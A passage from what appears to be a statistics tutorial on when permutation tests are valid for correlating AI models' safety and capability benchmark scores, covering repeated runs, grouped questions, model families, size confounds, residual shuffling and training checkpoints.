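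A permutation test across these runs is therefore valid, but its null hypothesis is only that the random differences between runs affect safety and capability independently. So rejecting it provides no evidence about any other recipe.

If the group instead repeats only the evaluation, testing one model eight times on each benchmark, the third safety run has no more connection with the third capability run than with the fifth. The pairing is arbitrary, so there is no correlation to estimate. Pairing is meaningful only if both runs in a pair share a condition that varies between pairs, such as the wording of the instructions. Any correlation would then reflect the effect of that condition on one model.

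Repeated runs of a model may also give nearly identical results. Didenko and colleagues ran most of their models 30 times on each of 225 scenarios at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable output. The typical model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of runs. Its 6,750 or more responses estimated its average only about as precisely as 227 independent responses would, barely more than the number of scenarios.

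### Independent given the question, correlated across questions

Whether repeated answers are independent depends on what a researcher holds fixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, show this with 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 estimation questions. The right answers covered an enormous range, so they measured each error in powers of ten and split it into parts:

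$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here $e_{jk}$ is the error of a model's $k$th answer to question $j$, and $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions. $c_j$ is the extra error the model makes every time it answers question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the remaining error in that answer.

Within one run, the remaining parts of two answers to the same question were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032 depending on the model. Across questions, the full errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, because both contained the same $c_j$. For answers from two different models, the correlation was 0.591.

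These numbers are consistent because a model's answers to a given question vary independently around a value that is often badly wrong. Averaging thirty answers reduces the variation but not the error in that value, and in the study it reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. The study gives good reason to treat one model's answers to one question as exchangeable within a run, but it doesn't support shuffling answers between questions or between models.

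The same data also show how repeated runs can stop being exchangeable. Some models' runs used two versions of the prompt. When Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each answer against the average for its question, ignoring which run it came from, answers from the same run correlated at up to 0.65 because the prompt had shifted them all together.

Changing the test prompt partway through can produce a false correlation between benchmarks. Suppose a group trains eight models from one recipe but tests four with an old prompt and four with a new one, and the new prompt raises both safety and capability scores. The two scores will correlate across the eight models even if the seeds affect them independently. Shuffling only among models tested with the same prompt avoids the problem. This leaves 4! × 4! = 576 orders instead of 8! = 40,320, which is still enough for a small p-value.

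### Five runs each of six models

Suppose the invented group tests six models from unrelated developers five times each on both benchmarks. It plots all 30 points to see whether more capable models tend to be safer, but it has only six independent observations for that question, one per model.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, advises researchers to find the level at which the experimental conditions are independently "re-rolled" and use that as the unit of analysis. In its example, a simulated network sends a million data packets in a single run, so the run is one unit observed a million times. Counting each packet as a separate unit is pseudoreplication, the mistake of treating repeated measurements as independent.

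*Measured or Real?* (2026) defines the value to be estimated for each unit as its average over all possible repetitions. For the invented group, that average is a model's true score on a benchmark, and the group wants to know how true scores on the two benchmarks correlate across models. Running each model more times brings its observed average closer to its true score, but the group needs more models to have more true scores to correlate.

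The p-value can depend heavily on whether models or runs are treated as the unit. Suppose the rank correlation between six models' average scores is 0.6. Of the 720 possible orders, 174 give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 0.24. If each model's five runs barely differ, the 30 points are nearly five copies of the same six. The correlation is still about 0.6, but the textbook formula for 30 independent points gives a p-value of about 0.0005.

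The effect on the false positive rate is just as large. With 30 points, Pearson's correlation is significant if it reaches about 0.36. A correlation that large occurs by chance 48% of the time across six independent models with normally distributed scores. If run-to-run noise makes up half the variance of each score, the pooled test still rejects a true null hypothesis roughly 15% of the time.

The group can shuffle the 30 pairs of scores in several ways, and each suits a different question.

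| What the group shuffles | Possible orders | What the test can answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 safety scores freely | 2.7 × 10³² | Neither question below, because runs of one model resemble each other |
| Whole models, keeping each one's five safety scores together | 720 | Do more capable models tend to be safer? |
| Safety scores within each model | 3.0 × 10¹² | Do a model's more capable runs tend to be its safer ones? |

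Shuffling whole models is valid if the six models are exchangeable. The simplest way is to average each model's five runs and shuffle the six averages. Shuffling within models doesn't require the models to be exchangeable, since each score stays within its own model. But it makes sense only if the five runs are five trained copies, each with its own safety and capability score. Even then, a significant result wouldn't show how capability and safety are related across models, because the two could rise together within every model and still move in opposite directions across models.

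The five runs are still useful because averaging them reduces the noise that weakens a correlation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much a model's responses vary.

Each model should preferably get the same number of runs. If the group tests an expensive model once and the others ten times, the expensive model's scores will be noisier on both benchmarks. That model is then more likely than the others to be an outlier on both, which breaks exchangeability even if all six models have the same true average.

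*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that when two models are compared on the same questions, counting copies of the results as new data can make the p-value arbitrarily small. Suppose that on a test of 30 questions, only the first model is right on eight, only the second is right on three, and they tie on the rest. A two-sided binomial test of eight against three gives a p-value of 0.23. If ten runs produce identical answers and a researcher counts them all, the comparison becomes 80 against 30 and the p-value falls to about 2 in a million.

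### Questions that share a passage or a topic

Questions, like runs, can depend on each other. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to get several of them wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models' average scores with and without allowing for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The 9,622 questions therefore gave as much information about the average score as about 9,622/3.05², or 1,030, independent questions would.

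On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%. Part of the difference is due to the number of questions per passage, which is about 16 in DROP and about three in RACE-H. The correction also depends on how strongly the answers within a passage are correlated, so a researcher can't calculate it from group size alone.

These corrections are for average scores. To test a correlation across questions, a researcher can shuffle whole groups of related questions. This is easy with MGSM, a test of school mathematics, because it has 250 problems, each in ten languages. A valid test of whether two models tend to fail on the same questions moves one model's ten scores for each problem together and keeps the languages in order, so there are 250 units to shuffle instead of 2,500.

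Researchers can't swap whole blocks of scores between passages with different numbers of questions. They can instead average each passage's scores and shuffle the averages, preferably among passages with similar numbers of questions, because an average over three questions is noisier than one over sixteen.

The same approach works for comparing two models' overall scores. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can set up software, has tasks in 14 families that share parts of a working environment. For each task, *FDE-Bench* subtracts one model's result from the other's. Under the null hypothesis, the data would be equally likely with the two models' names swapped, so the test reverses the sign of every difference in a family together, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible arrangements. In one comparison, 24 of them produced a difference at least as large as the observed one, for a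 p-value of 0.0015.

Rewording a question doesn't create a new unit either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which turns 195 rows of data into 75 units. According to the paper, one set of its measurements still counts each row separately, which gives about two and a half times as many nominal observations as its rule allows.

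Topics are harder to handle than passages because a benchmark may not label them. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, by Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to detect links between questions. They made a table with a row for each question and a column for each model, then shuffled each column separately. This kept each model's average score but broke any link between questions. Questions had more similar patterns of right and wrong answers in the real tables than in the shuffled ones. Reweighting the questions to account for these links moved some models by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

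That test doesn't show that the links come from shared topics. Two easy questions that every model gets right have identical rows even if their topics differ, and shuffling each column separately destroys this pattern too. Ailem and colleagues also examined the questions' meanings and concluded that similar meaning explains some of the links, but common points of failure are the more likely source.

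### Pairs of models

Some studies plot one point for every pair of models, for example to test whether models with more similar training data also make more similar mistakes. Ten models give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them, so a single unusual model affects a fifth of the points.

Suppose one of the ten models has unusual training data and also makes unusual mistakes. Its nine pairs have a distance of 1 on both measures, and the other 36 pairs have a distance of 0. The correlation across the 45 pairs is 1. If the researcher shuffles the 45 distances on one measure freely, the chance that all nine 1s match those on the other measure is 1 in 886 million.

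That p-value is far too small, because the only evidence is that the same model is the odd one out on both measures. The Mantel test instead shuffles the model labels on one of the measures. This moves all nine of a model's distances together, so every shuffled table is one that ten models could have produced. The odd model keeps its place in one out of ten relabellings, so the p-value is 0.1.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) used this test to compare language editions of Wikipedia. The study measured how differently each pair of editions presents a set of concepts, then tested whether pairs that are far apart in one subject area are also far apart in another. The 190 pairs came from only 20 languages, so the study shuffled the language labels, repeating this 10,000 times.

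The problem also arises with several outputs from a single model. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers, based on how similar the answers are. Each answer contributes to several similarity scores, so the scores are not exchangeable. The test therefore shuffles the answers between the two prompts and recalculates the scores after each shuffle.

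Another option is to resample models instead of pairs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models, which form 703 pairs, with each model appearing in 37 of them. They measured how differently two models write and asked whether pairs that differ more are less likely to share wrong answers. To estimate the uncertainty on each benchmark, they resampled the 38 models with replacement 2,000 times.

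Over ten benchmarks, the average correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. That interval treats the benchmarks as the sampling units, but all ten used the same 38 models. It therefore measures how much the correlation varies between benchmarks and may understate how much the average would change with different models.

Relabelling whole models accounts for the dependence between pairs that share a model, but the test still requires the models to be exchangeable. Guillot and Rousset found false positives in ecology from Mantel tests, even though those tests correctly relabelled whole places.

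## What goes wrong when the models come from a few families and differ in size?

Models from one family can have similar scores on both benchmarks even when safety and capability are unrelated. In the extreme case described earlier, where every member of a family had the same score, the permutation test rejected a true null hypothesis every time. Scores vary more within real families, and how badly the test fails depends on how much of the total variation lies between families.

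### How families inflate chance correlations

Suppose the invented group now has 20 models, five from each of four families. For model $i$ in family $f$, the capability score $X$ and the safety score $Y$ are

$$X_{fi} = A_f + U_{fi}, \qquad Y_{fi} = B_f + V_{fi}$$

Here all models in a family share $A_f$ and $B_f$, while $U_{fi}$ and $V_{fi}$ are specific to each model. All four are independent of one another, so safety and capability are unrelated. Let $s_X$ be the share of the variance in capability that lies between families, and $s_Y$ the same share for safety.

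With $F$ families of $m$ models, or $n$ models in all, there are $F-1$ independent comparisons between families and $n-F$ within them. If each score has a total variance of 1, a between-family comparison of capability scores has variance $b_X = 1 - s_X + m s_X$, and a within-family comparison has variance $w_X = 1 - s_X$. The same formulas give $b_Y$ and $w_Y$. The variance of the chance correlation is then about

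$$\text{Var}(r) \approx \frac{(F-1)\,b_X b_Y + (n-F)\,w_X w_Y}{\big[(F-1)b_X+(n-F)w_X\big]\big[(F-1)b_Y+(n-F)w_Y\big]}$$

This is approximate because it uses the average spread of the scores instead of their spread in a particular sample.

If 80% of the variance of both scores lies between families, $b$ is 4.2 and $w$ is 0.2. The variance of the correlation is $(3 \times 4.2^2 + 16 \times 0.2^2)/15.8^2$, or about 0.215, so its standard deviation is 0.46. The three comparisons between families account for 99% of the numerator. Shuffled correlations always have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.23 for 20 models, about half the standard deviation of the correlations that actually occur by chance.

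A nominal 5% test rejects when the correlation is beyond about ±0.45. If the chance correlations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.46, this happens about 33% of the time. If they behave like correlations across 5.7 independent models, which have the same standard deviation, it happens about 40% of the time. Both rates are approximations, but they are far above 5%.

The next table uses the bell curve for other shares. The effective sample size in the table is the number of independent models across which the correlation would vary just as much.

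| Share between families, capability | Share between families, safety | Standard deviation of the correlation | Effective sample size | Approximate false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.23 | 20 | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.25 | 18 | 7% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.30 | 12 | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 10 | 17% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.46 | 5.7 | 33% |

Family structure in capability alone does not invalidate the test. If $s_Y$ is zero, $b_Y$ and $w_Y$ are both 1, and the formula reduces to $1/(n-1)$, the value under shuffling. This agrees with the earlier proof that the test needs only one of the two sets of scores to be exchangeable.

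Adding more models from the same families makes the test worse. With ten models in each of the four families, the correlation's standard deviation would still be 0.45, but shuffling the 40 models would produce correlations with a standard deviation of only 0.16, so the false positive rate would rise to nearly half. With twenty models in ten pairs, the rate would be about 13%.

There is some direct evidence that families differ this much. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared an internal property of 17 models and found that it varied little within families relative to how much it varied between them at matched sizes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared which questions 17 vision-language models got right and found an average correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. The gap is in the expected direction,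 but these correlations, like the error correlations discussed earlier, don't describe total scores.

### A study of 21 models from five families

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) encountered the family problem and tested for it in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They wanted to know which measurements of a model's inner workings predict how well it applies a skill learned in English to other languages. They fine-tuned 21 models on English examples of five tasks, then tested them in up to nine other languages. A model's transfer score is its average result.

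They compared four measures of how far a model represents different languages in the same way:

- ILO takes the model's internal representation of each piece of text and checks how often its five nearest neighbours come from other languages.
- ANC checks whether individual neurons respond alike to a sentence and its translation.
- CKA compares the overall geometry of two languages' representations.
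- λ fits a cluster to each language and counts how often a piece of text fits another language's cluster better than its own.

Holmström and colleagues used 21 models: five from each of the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3 families, and SmolLM3. They calculated Spearman correlations with transfer and ran two permutation tests, each with 10,000 shuffles. In one test, they shuffled the transfer scores among all the models, and in the other, only within each family.

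| Measure | Correlation across 21 models | p-value, shuffling all models | p-value, shuffling within families | Correlation within BLOOM / OPT / Qwen3 / XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.90 / 1.00 / 1.00 / −0.10 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.0001 | 0.405 | 0.90 / 1.00 / 0.70 / −0.70 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.60 / −0.90 / 0.70 / 0.30 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.558 | 0.931 | 0.00 / −0.40 / −0.50 / −0.10 |

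The ordinary permutation test gives ANC the smallest p-value possible with 10,000 shuffles. When shuffling is restricted to models within the same family, 40% of shuffles produce a correlation at least as strong as the observed 0.84. Holmström and colleagues conclude that ANC's link with transfer depends on differences between families, and they recommend ILO as the main measure. They acknowledge that their between-family sample size is "closer to five" than to 21, because models in a family share architecture, data and tokenizer.

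The invented example is realistic. In the scores from the paper's appendix, about 83% of the variance in ILO and 84% of the variance in transfer lies between the four larger families. OPT, which was trained mostly on English text, scores lowest on both, and Qwen3 scores high on both. Without OPT, ILO's correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.78 and ANC's from 0.84 to 0.64.

In the same scores, little of ILO's correlation depends on the order of models within families. If the transfer scores were shuffled at random within every family, the correlation across all 21 models would still average about 0.78. The p-value of 0.014 therefore applies only to the increase from 0.78 to the observed 0.90.

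### What within-family shuffling costs

Shuffling within families is a restricted permutation that keeps each score in its own family. The shared parts $A_f$ and $B_f$ are therefore the same in every shuffle, and only the individual parts move. The test is valid if, within each family, the models are exchangeable on at least one of the two scores. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe the same set of shuffles for experiments that randomly assign treatments within groups, where exchangeability holds by design.

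One drawback of shuffling scores only within families is that a family with a single model can't affect the p-value. SmolLM3 has the highest ILO of the 21 models and one of the highest transfer scores, but it is the only model in its family, so it keeps its own score in every shuffle.

Shuffling only within small families also leaves few arrangements. If the invented group's eight models came in four pairs, the two models in each pair could only be swapped or left in place, giving $2^4 = 16$ arrangements. The smallest one-sided p-value would be 1/16, or 0.0625, so no correlation could be significant at 0.05. Larger samples avoid this limit. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from eight families, with five GPT models, two families of three, four pairs and one model on its own. Within-family shuffling would leave 5! × 3! × 3! × 2⁴ = 69,120 arrangements out of 2.4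 × 10¹⁸, enough for a small p-value. But there would be only 12 independent comparisons within families, four of them between GPT models.

Researchers can be tempted to accept weaker evidence when a family-aware test has little power. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* tests whether its 17 models differ by family and reports that the result stays significant whichever family is left out, but the p-value is 0.125 without the GPT-2 models and 0.061 without the Gemma models.

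Shuffling within families also can't detect a real relation that appears only in differences between families. This could happen if developers who build more capable models also train them more carefully for safety. A high p-value from this test, such as ANC's 0.405, is no evidence against such a relation.

To test the between-family relation, a researcher can treat each family as one unit and shuffle the family averages. In Holmström and colleagues' data, the five families rank in the same order on ILO and transfer: OPT, BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3, SmolLM3. Perfect agreement among five units has a two-sided p-value of 0.017, which is fairly good evidence. The result depends on including OPT, since four families could not give a significant rank correlation. The test also assumes that the families are exchangeable, which may not hold because Meta built both OPT and XGLM.

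Another option is to shuffle whole families, keeping each family's safety scores together and in order of size. *Multi-level block permutation* describes this method for brain-imaging data. With four families of five models, it allows only 4! = 24 arrangements.

The result of a within-family test can also depend on how the statistic combines the families. Holmström and colleagues recalculated the correlation across all 21 models after each shuffle, which gives more weight to families whose models are far apart in the overall ranking. The five OPT models are the five lowest on both ILO and transfer, so shuffling them hardly changes the overall correlation, and the perfect agreement between their ILO and transfer rankings has almost no effect on the test result.

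One could instead average the four within-family correlations, giving each family equal weight. The one-sided p-value would then be about 0.002 for ILO, 0.03 for ANC and 0.26 for λ, so ANC would pass at the usual threshold and λ would no longer come close. Either statistic is valid, but a researcher has to choose one before seeing the results. The paper's statement that only ILO passes the within-family test is true for the statistic it used.

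ILO's p-value of 0.014 also appears to be one-sided. The usual way to make the test two-sided is to ignore the sign of each correlation, which makes no difference here because practically every within-family shuffle gives ILO a positive correlation. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes another valid method, doubling the smaller one-sided p-value, which gives 0.028. Since the study tested four measures, a Bonferroni correction would raise even the one-sided value to 0.056.

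### Size and capability as common causes

Within-family shuffling assumes that a family's members are interchangeable, but they usually differ in size. Larger models tend to score higher on many benchmarks, which can make two scores correlate inside every family.

Suppose that within each family, size has a correlation of 0.8 with capability and 0.8 with safety, and the two scores are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation within each family is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With four families of five models, a within-family test would reject independence about 80% of the time. The rejection would be correct, but the scores would depend on each other only because larger models do better on both benchmarks.

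In the multilingual study, the BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3 models rank in exactly the same order by ILO as by size (the number of parameters, or adjustable values), so a rank test within those families can't separate the two. Size predicts transfer better than ILO does, with rank correlations of 0.90 in BLOOM, 1.00 in OPT, 1.00 in Qwen3 and 0.90 in XGLM. With equal weight for each family, only 125 of the 207 million possible arrangements give an average correlation at least this high, for a one-sided p-value of about 6 in 10 million. Size doesn't measure how a model represents languages, yet it gets a far lower p-value than ILO in the within-family test.

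Not every measure rises or falls steadily with model size. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model scored between 0.214 and 0.275, with no steady trend. A researcher can check for a trend with size before deciding whether within-family shuffling is safe.

General capability can act as a common cause even among models of the same size, much as student ability did in the 2013 class. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured how many independent ways a set of benchmark scores varies. If $k$ benchmarks have a mean squared correlation $\overline{r^2}$ with one another, this number is

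$$d = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

$d$ equals $k$ if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. For 12 benchmarks and 295 models, $d$ was 2.11, corresponding to a typical correlation of about 0.65 between two benchmarks. Wang attributes this low value mainly to a single capability factor. Among the better-scoring half of the models, $d$ was 4.80, corresponding to a typical correlation of about 0.37. Comparing only strong models therefore weakens the common cause but doesn't remove it. None of the 12 benchmarks measured safety directly, so the figures for safety scores could be lower.

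Whether to control for size depends on the claim. Researchers should control for size if they claim that a new safety benchmark measures something other than scale. They may not want to if they claim that more capable models tend to be safer, because one way developers make models more capable is by making them larger. With size controlled for, they would be testing whether models that are more capable than their size predicts are also safer than their size predicts.

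### Combining the controls for size and family

A partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related after removing what a third variable predicts about each of them. For scores $x$ and $y$ and a control variable $z$, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Across all 21 models, ILO and transfer have a rank correlation of 0.90. Size correlates with ILO at about 0.60 and with transfer at about 0.70, so the partial correlation controlling for size is (0.90 − 0.42)/0.57, or 0.84. Holmström and colleagues report the same value and conclude that model size does not account for the association.

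Size predicts transfer poorly across families. OPT's largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, has a transfer score of 0.41, while Qwen3's smallest, with 0.6 billion, scores 0.56. Controlling for size therefore removes almost none of the differences between families. Shuffling within families removes those differences but leaves the effect of size. Holmström and colleagues applied the two controls in separate analyses and report no model-level test that combines them.

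The published scores are enough to try it. For each model, the calculation below subtracts the family's average score from the model's score, and the family's average log parameter count from the model's log parameter count. It then computes the ordinary Pearson correlation between the results.

| Pair, within families | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ILO and transfer | 0.61 |
| Size and transfer | 0.93 |
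| Size and ILO | 0.64 |
| ILO and transfer, after also removing size | 0.05 |

After controlling for both family and size, ILO and transfer are almost uncorrelated. Leaving out XGLM's largest model, which has an unusually low ILO and a high transfer score, raises the correlation only to 0.10. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.45 to 0.54, and it assumes that size has the same effect in every family. ILO could still predict transfer moderately well beyond family and size, but the paper's evidence doesn't establish this, even though the correlation held up under each control separately.

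Holmström and colleagues come closest to combining the controls by analyzing each model separately, which keeps both size and family fixed. They test whether the languages that mix most with others in a model's representations are also the ones it transfers to best. The correlation is positive in 20 of the 21 models, with a median of 0.68 for ILO. It is slightly higher, at 0.77, for ANC computed between each language and English.

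That analysis has 189 points, from nine languages in each of 21 models, but the language should be treated as the independent unit. Many of the models transfer well to Spanish and badly to Turkish, so their results are related. The test shuffles the languages separately in each model, which breaks up this shared pattern, so the p-value, which is below 0.001, is probably too small. A safer test would reorder the nine languages in the same way for every model, leaving 9! = 362,880 arrangements.

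Each control variable also has the same effect on the test as losing one model, because the textbook test of a partial correlation with $k$ control variables has $n-2-k$ degrees of freedom. Controlling for four families takes three variables, and controlling for size takes one more. With 20 models, the partial correlation has to reach 0.50 to be significant, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary correlation. With eight models, two from each family, it would have to reach 0.95.

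Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. BLOOM-3B and SmolLM3-3B both have about three billion parameters, but SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of text and BLOOM on 350 billion, and their transfer scores are 0.65 and 0.55. If an underlying capability has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two benchmark scores and with recorded size, and is the only connection among them, controlling for size reduces the correlation between the benchmarks only from 0.64 to 0.39. Developers don't publish parameter counts for many commercial models.

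### Shuffling residuals

The textbook test of a partial correlation assumes roughly normal scores. David Freedman and David Lane proposed a permutation version in 1983, which shuffles residuals, the parts of the scores that the control variables don't predict. For the invented group it would work as follows:

1. Predict each model's safety score from its family and size by linear regression, and record the residual.
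2. Do the same for capability, and correlate the two sets of residuals. This is the observed partial correlation.
3. Shuffle the safety residuals among the models and add them to the predicted safety scores, which gives an artificial set of scores.
4. Repeat the regression on the artificial safety scores and recalculate the partial correlation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and calculate the p-value with the $(b+1)/(m+1)$ rule.

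The residuals stand in for the errors, which are the differences between the actual scores and the scores that the true effects of family and size would predict. The errors may be exchangeable, but the residuals generally aren't, because the regression constrains them. For example, if there are four families of two models each, removing each family's average leaves two equal and opposite residuals per family, such as +3 and −3. The eight residuals therefore contain only four independent numbers, and shuffling them freely can put +3 and −5 in the same family, which the regression could not produce.

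The second regression, in step 4, largely fixes this by removing the family averages again. If the group skipped it and shuffled the eight residuals from four pairs, a nominal 5% test would reject about 18% of the time with normally distributed scores. A researcher who subtracts family averages and then runs an ordinary permutation test on the residuals makes this mistake.

Even with the second regression, the method is only approximate. *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020) says that Freedman and Lane first presented it as "an alternative interpretation of a reported significance level" rather than a formal test. *Residual permutation test for regression coefficient testing* (2022) notes that Freedman and Lane proved it valid for large samples with a fixed number of control variables, and that exact tests have appeared only recently. Ritzwoller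 and colleagues warn that shuffling residuals "need not provide error control" and point to a modification by DiCiccio and Romano.

Shuffling residuals often works well in practice. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, which covers brain-imaging data, recommends it after comparing several alternatives, and allows researchers to restrict the shuffling to within blocks. *Permutation testing in high-dimensional linear models* (2020) reports that with normally distributed errors, the method's false positive rate and power stay very close to those of the standard test. The invented group would therefore gain little from residual shuffling unless its scores were far from normal.

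According to *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017), Freedman and Lane advised against their method when a control variable has large outliers or is closely related to the variable under test. AI comparisons often have both problems. One model may be many times larger than the rest, and capability may track size so closely that little variation in capability remains after adjusting for size. Taking the logarithm of size helps with the outliers but not with the close relation.

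### Tests of conditional independence

Partial correlation removes only straight-line effects of size. If safety and capability both rise quickly with size among small models and then level off, their residuals can still correlate. The more general null hypothesis is conditional independence, which here means that among models of the same family and size, capability does not help predict safety.

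*Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (Ai and Niu, 2026) describes a test that allows flexible prediction methods, including machine learning. The test predicts both scores from the control variables, multiplies each model's two residuals, and divides the average product by an estimate of its standard error. It then shuffles the original capability scores, predicts them again from the control variables, and recalculates the statistic. The shuffling breaks the link between capability and size, which would normally make the test invalid, but dividing by the standard error corrects for this in large samples.

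In small samples, the guarantee holds only if capability is independent of safety and the control variables taken together. A control is necessary when capability depends on size, but then the test is guaranteed to be valid only in the limit of many models, and only if the predictions are accurate enough. Ai and Niu also assume that the units are independent draws, so models with a shared ancestor would still need separate treatment.

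No future method can remove this limitation entirely. Ai and Niu cite a theorem by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters that applies when the control variable is continuous, as size effectively is. If a test keeps its false positive rate at 5% under every possible form of conditional independence, it can't detect any real relation more than 5% of the time. This is because an arbitrarily complicated effect of size could produce almost any pattern in the scores. A useful test therefore has to assume something about that effect, such as that it is smooth or follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Eight or even 20 models are too few to check this assumption. A hierarchical model also needs assumptions like this, but they are explicit.

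A researcher who can choose the models can avoid much of this by taking one of similar size from each family. Holmström and colleagues' data include five between 2.7 and 4 billion parameters:

| Model | ILO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| BLOOM-3B | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| XGLM-2.9B | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The rank correlation of 0.9 is not significant with five models, and differences in training data could explain it. With ten unrelated families, a correlation of 0.65 would be significant.

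## Can checkpoints from one training run be shuffled?

Ten unrelated models of similar size are hard to find, but a single training run can supply ten checkpoints. Suppose the invented group tests ten checkpoints from one run, and both capability and safety rise from each checkpoint to the next. The rank correlation is 1, and shuffling gives a two-sided p-value of 2/10!, or about 5.5 in 10 million. But the total electricity used by the run also rises at every checkpoint, so it would correlate with safety just as strongly and get the same p-value.

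Shuffling checkpoints from one training run produces unrealistic orders. Each checkpoint inherits its weights from the one before, so neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores, and training pushes many scores in one direction. A safety score that goes from 40 to 70 and back to 45 would be very unusual in a real run, yet the test gives that order the same probability as a steady rise. Plain shuffling would still be valid if even one of the two lists were exchangeable and independent of the other, but with checkpoints, usually neither is exchangeable.

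### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, experimented with random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. Pairs of unrelated walks often had large correlations. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, recounts that Granger and Newbold discussed this problem in 1974 and that Phillips worked out the distribution of these correlations in 1986. The correlations don't shrink towards zero as the series get longer.

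For long random walks, Pearson's correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.49, roughly the same as for five independent points. Shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which keeps falling as the number of checkpoints, $n$, grows. Saving the model more often therefore makes the test worse. If the unshuffled correlations behave like those across five independent points, a nominal 5% test would reject about 25% of the time with 10 checkpoints, 55% with 30 and 75% with 100.

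Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, showed that the same thing happens with distance correlation, which can also detect curved relations. Instead of comparing each score with the average, it compares the scores with each other. For every pair of checkpoints $i$ and $j$, let $a_{ij} = |x_i - x_j|$ be the distance between their scores on one measure. Subtracting the averages of row $i$ and column $j$ and adding back the overall average gives $A_{ij}$. The other measure gives $B_{ij}$ in the same way. The distance correlation $R$ is then the square root of

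$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}}$$

$R$ lies between 0 and 1. It is high when checkpoints that are far apart on one measure also tend to be far apart on the other. If the pairs of scores are drawn independently of each other, its population value is zero only if the two measures are independent.

Zhu and Xie simulated 2,000 pairs of independent random walks at each of several lengths. With 5,000 points, the average distance correlation was 0.50, and 82% of the pairs exceeded 0.3. The steps that made up the same walks had an average distance correlation of only 0.025. They then ran permutation tests on 300 new pairs at each of three lengths:

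| Points in each series | Share rejected at 5%, random walks | Share rejected at 5%, the steps alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 5.0% |

They also proved that the rejection rate for random walks tends to 100% as the series get longer, whatever threshold the researcher chooses. The proof uses $T$, the average of the products $A_{ij}B_{ij}$. If $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average distances on the two measures, then over all shuffles $T$ averages exactly $\bar a\,\bar b/(n-1)$. A quantity that is never negative can't exceed its average by a large factor very often, so the p-value satisfies

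$$p \le \frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{(n-1)\,T}$$

For random walks, the ratio $\bar a\,\bar b/T$ varies from pair to pair but does not grow with $n$, so the factor $n-1$ makes the p-value approach zero as $n$ increases.

A random walk does not describe training well. It has no preferred direction and can drift without limit, whereas training reduces the loss, usually in smaller and smaller steps, and most scores eventually level off. The result still shows that dependence of each value on the previous one is enough to invalidate the test, even if neither measure has a trend.

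### Scores that fluctuate around a fixed level

A milder case is a stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Late in training, two scores may have stopped rising and merely fluctuate, with each checkpoint still resembling the last. Let $a$ be the correlation between successive values of one score, and $b$ the same for the other. If the dependence fades geometrically, so that values two checkpoints apart have a correlation of $a^2$, three apart $a^3$ and so on, the effective sample size for testing the correlation is about

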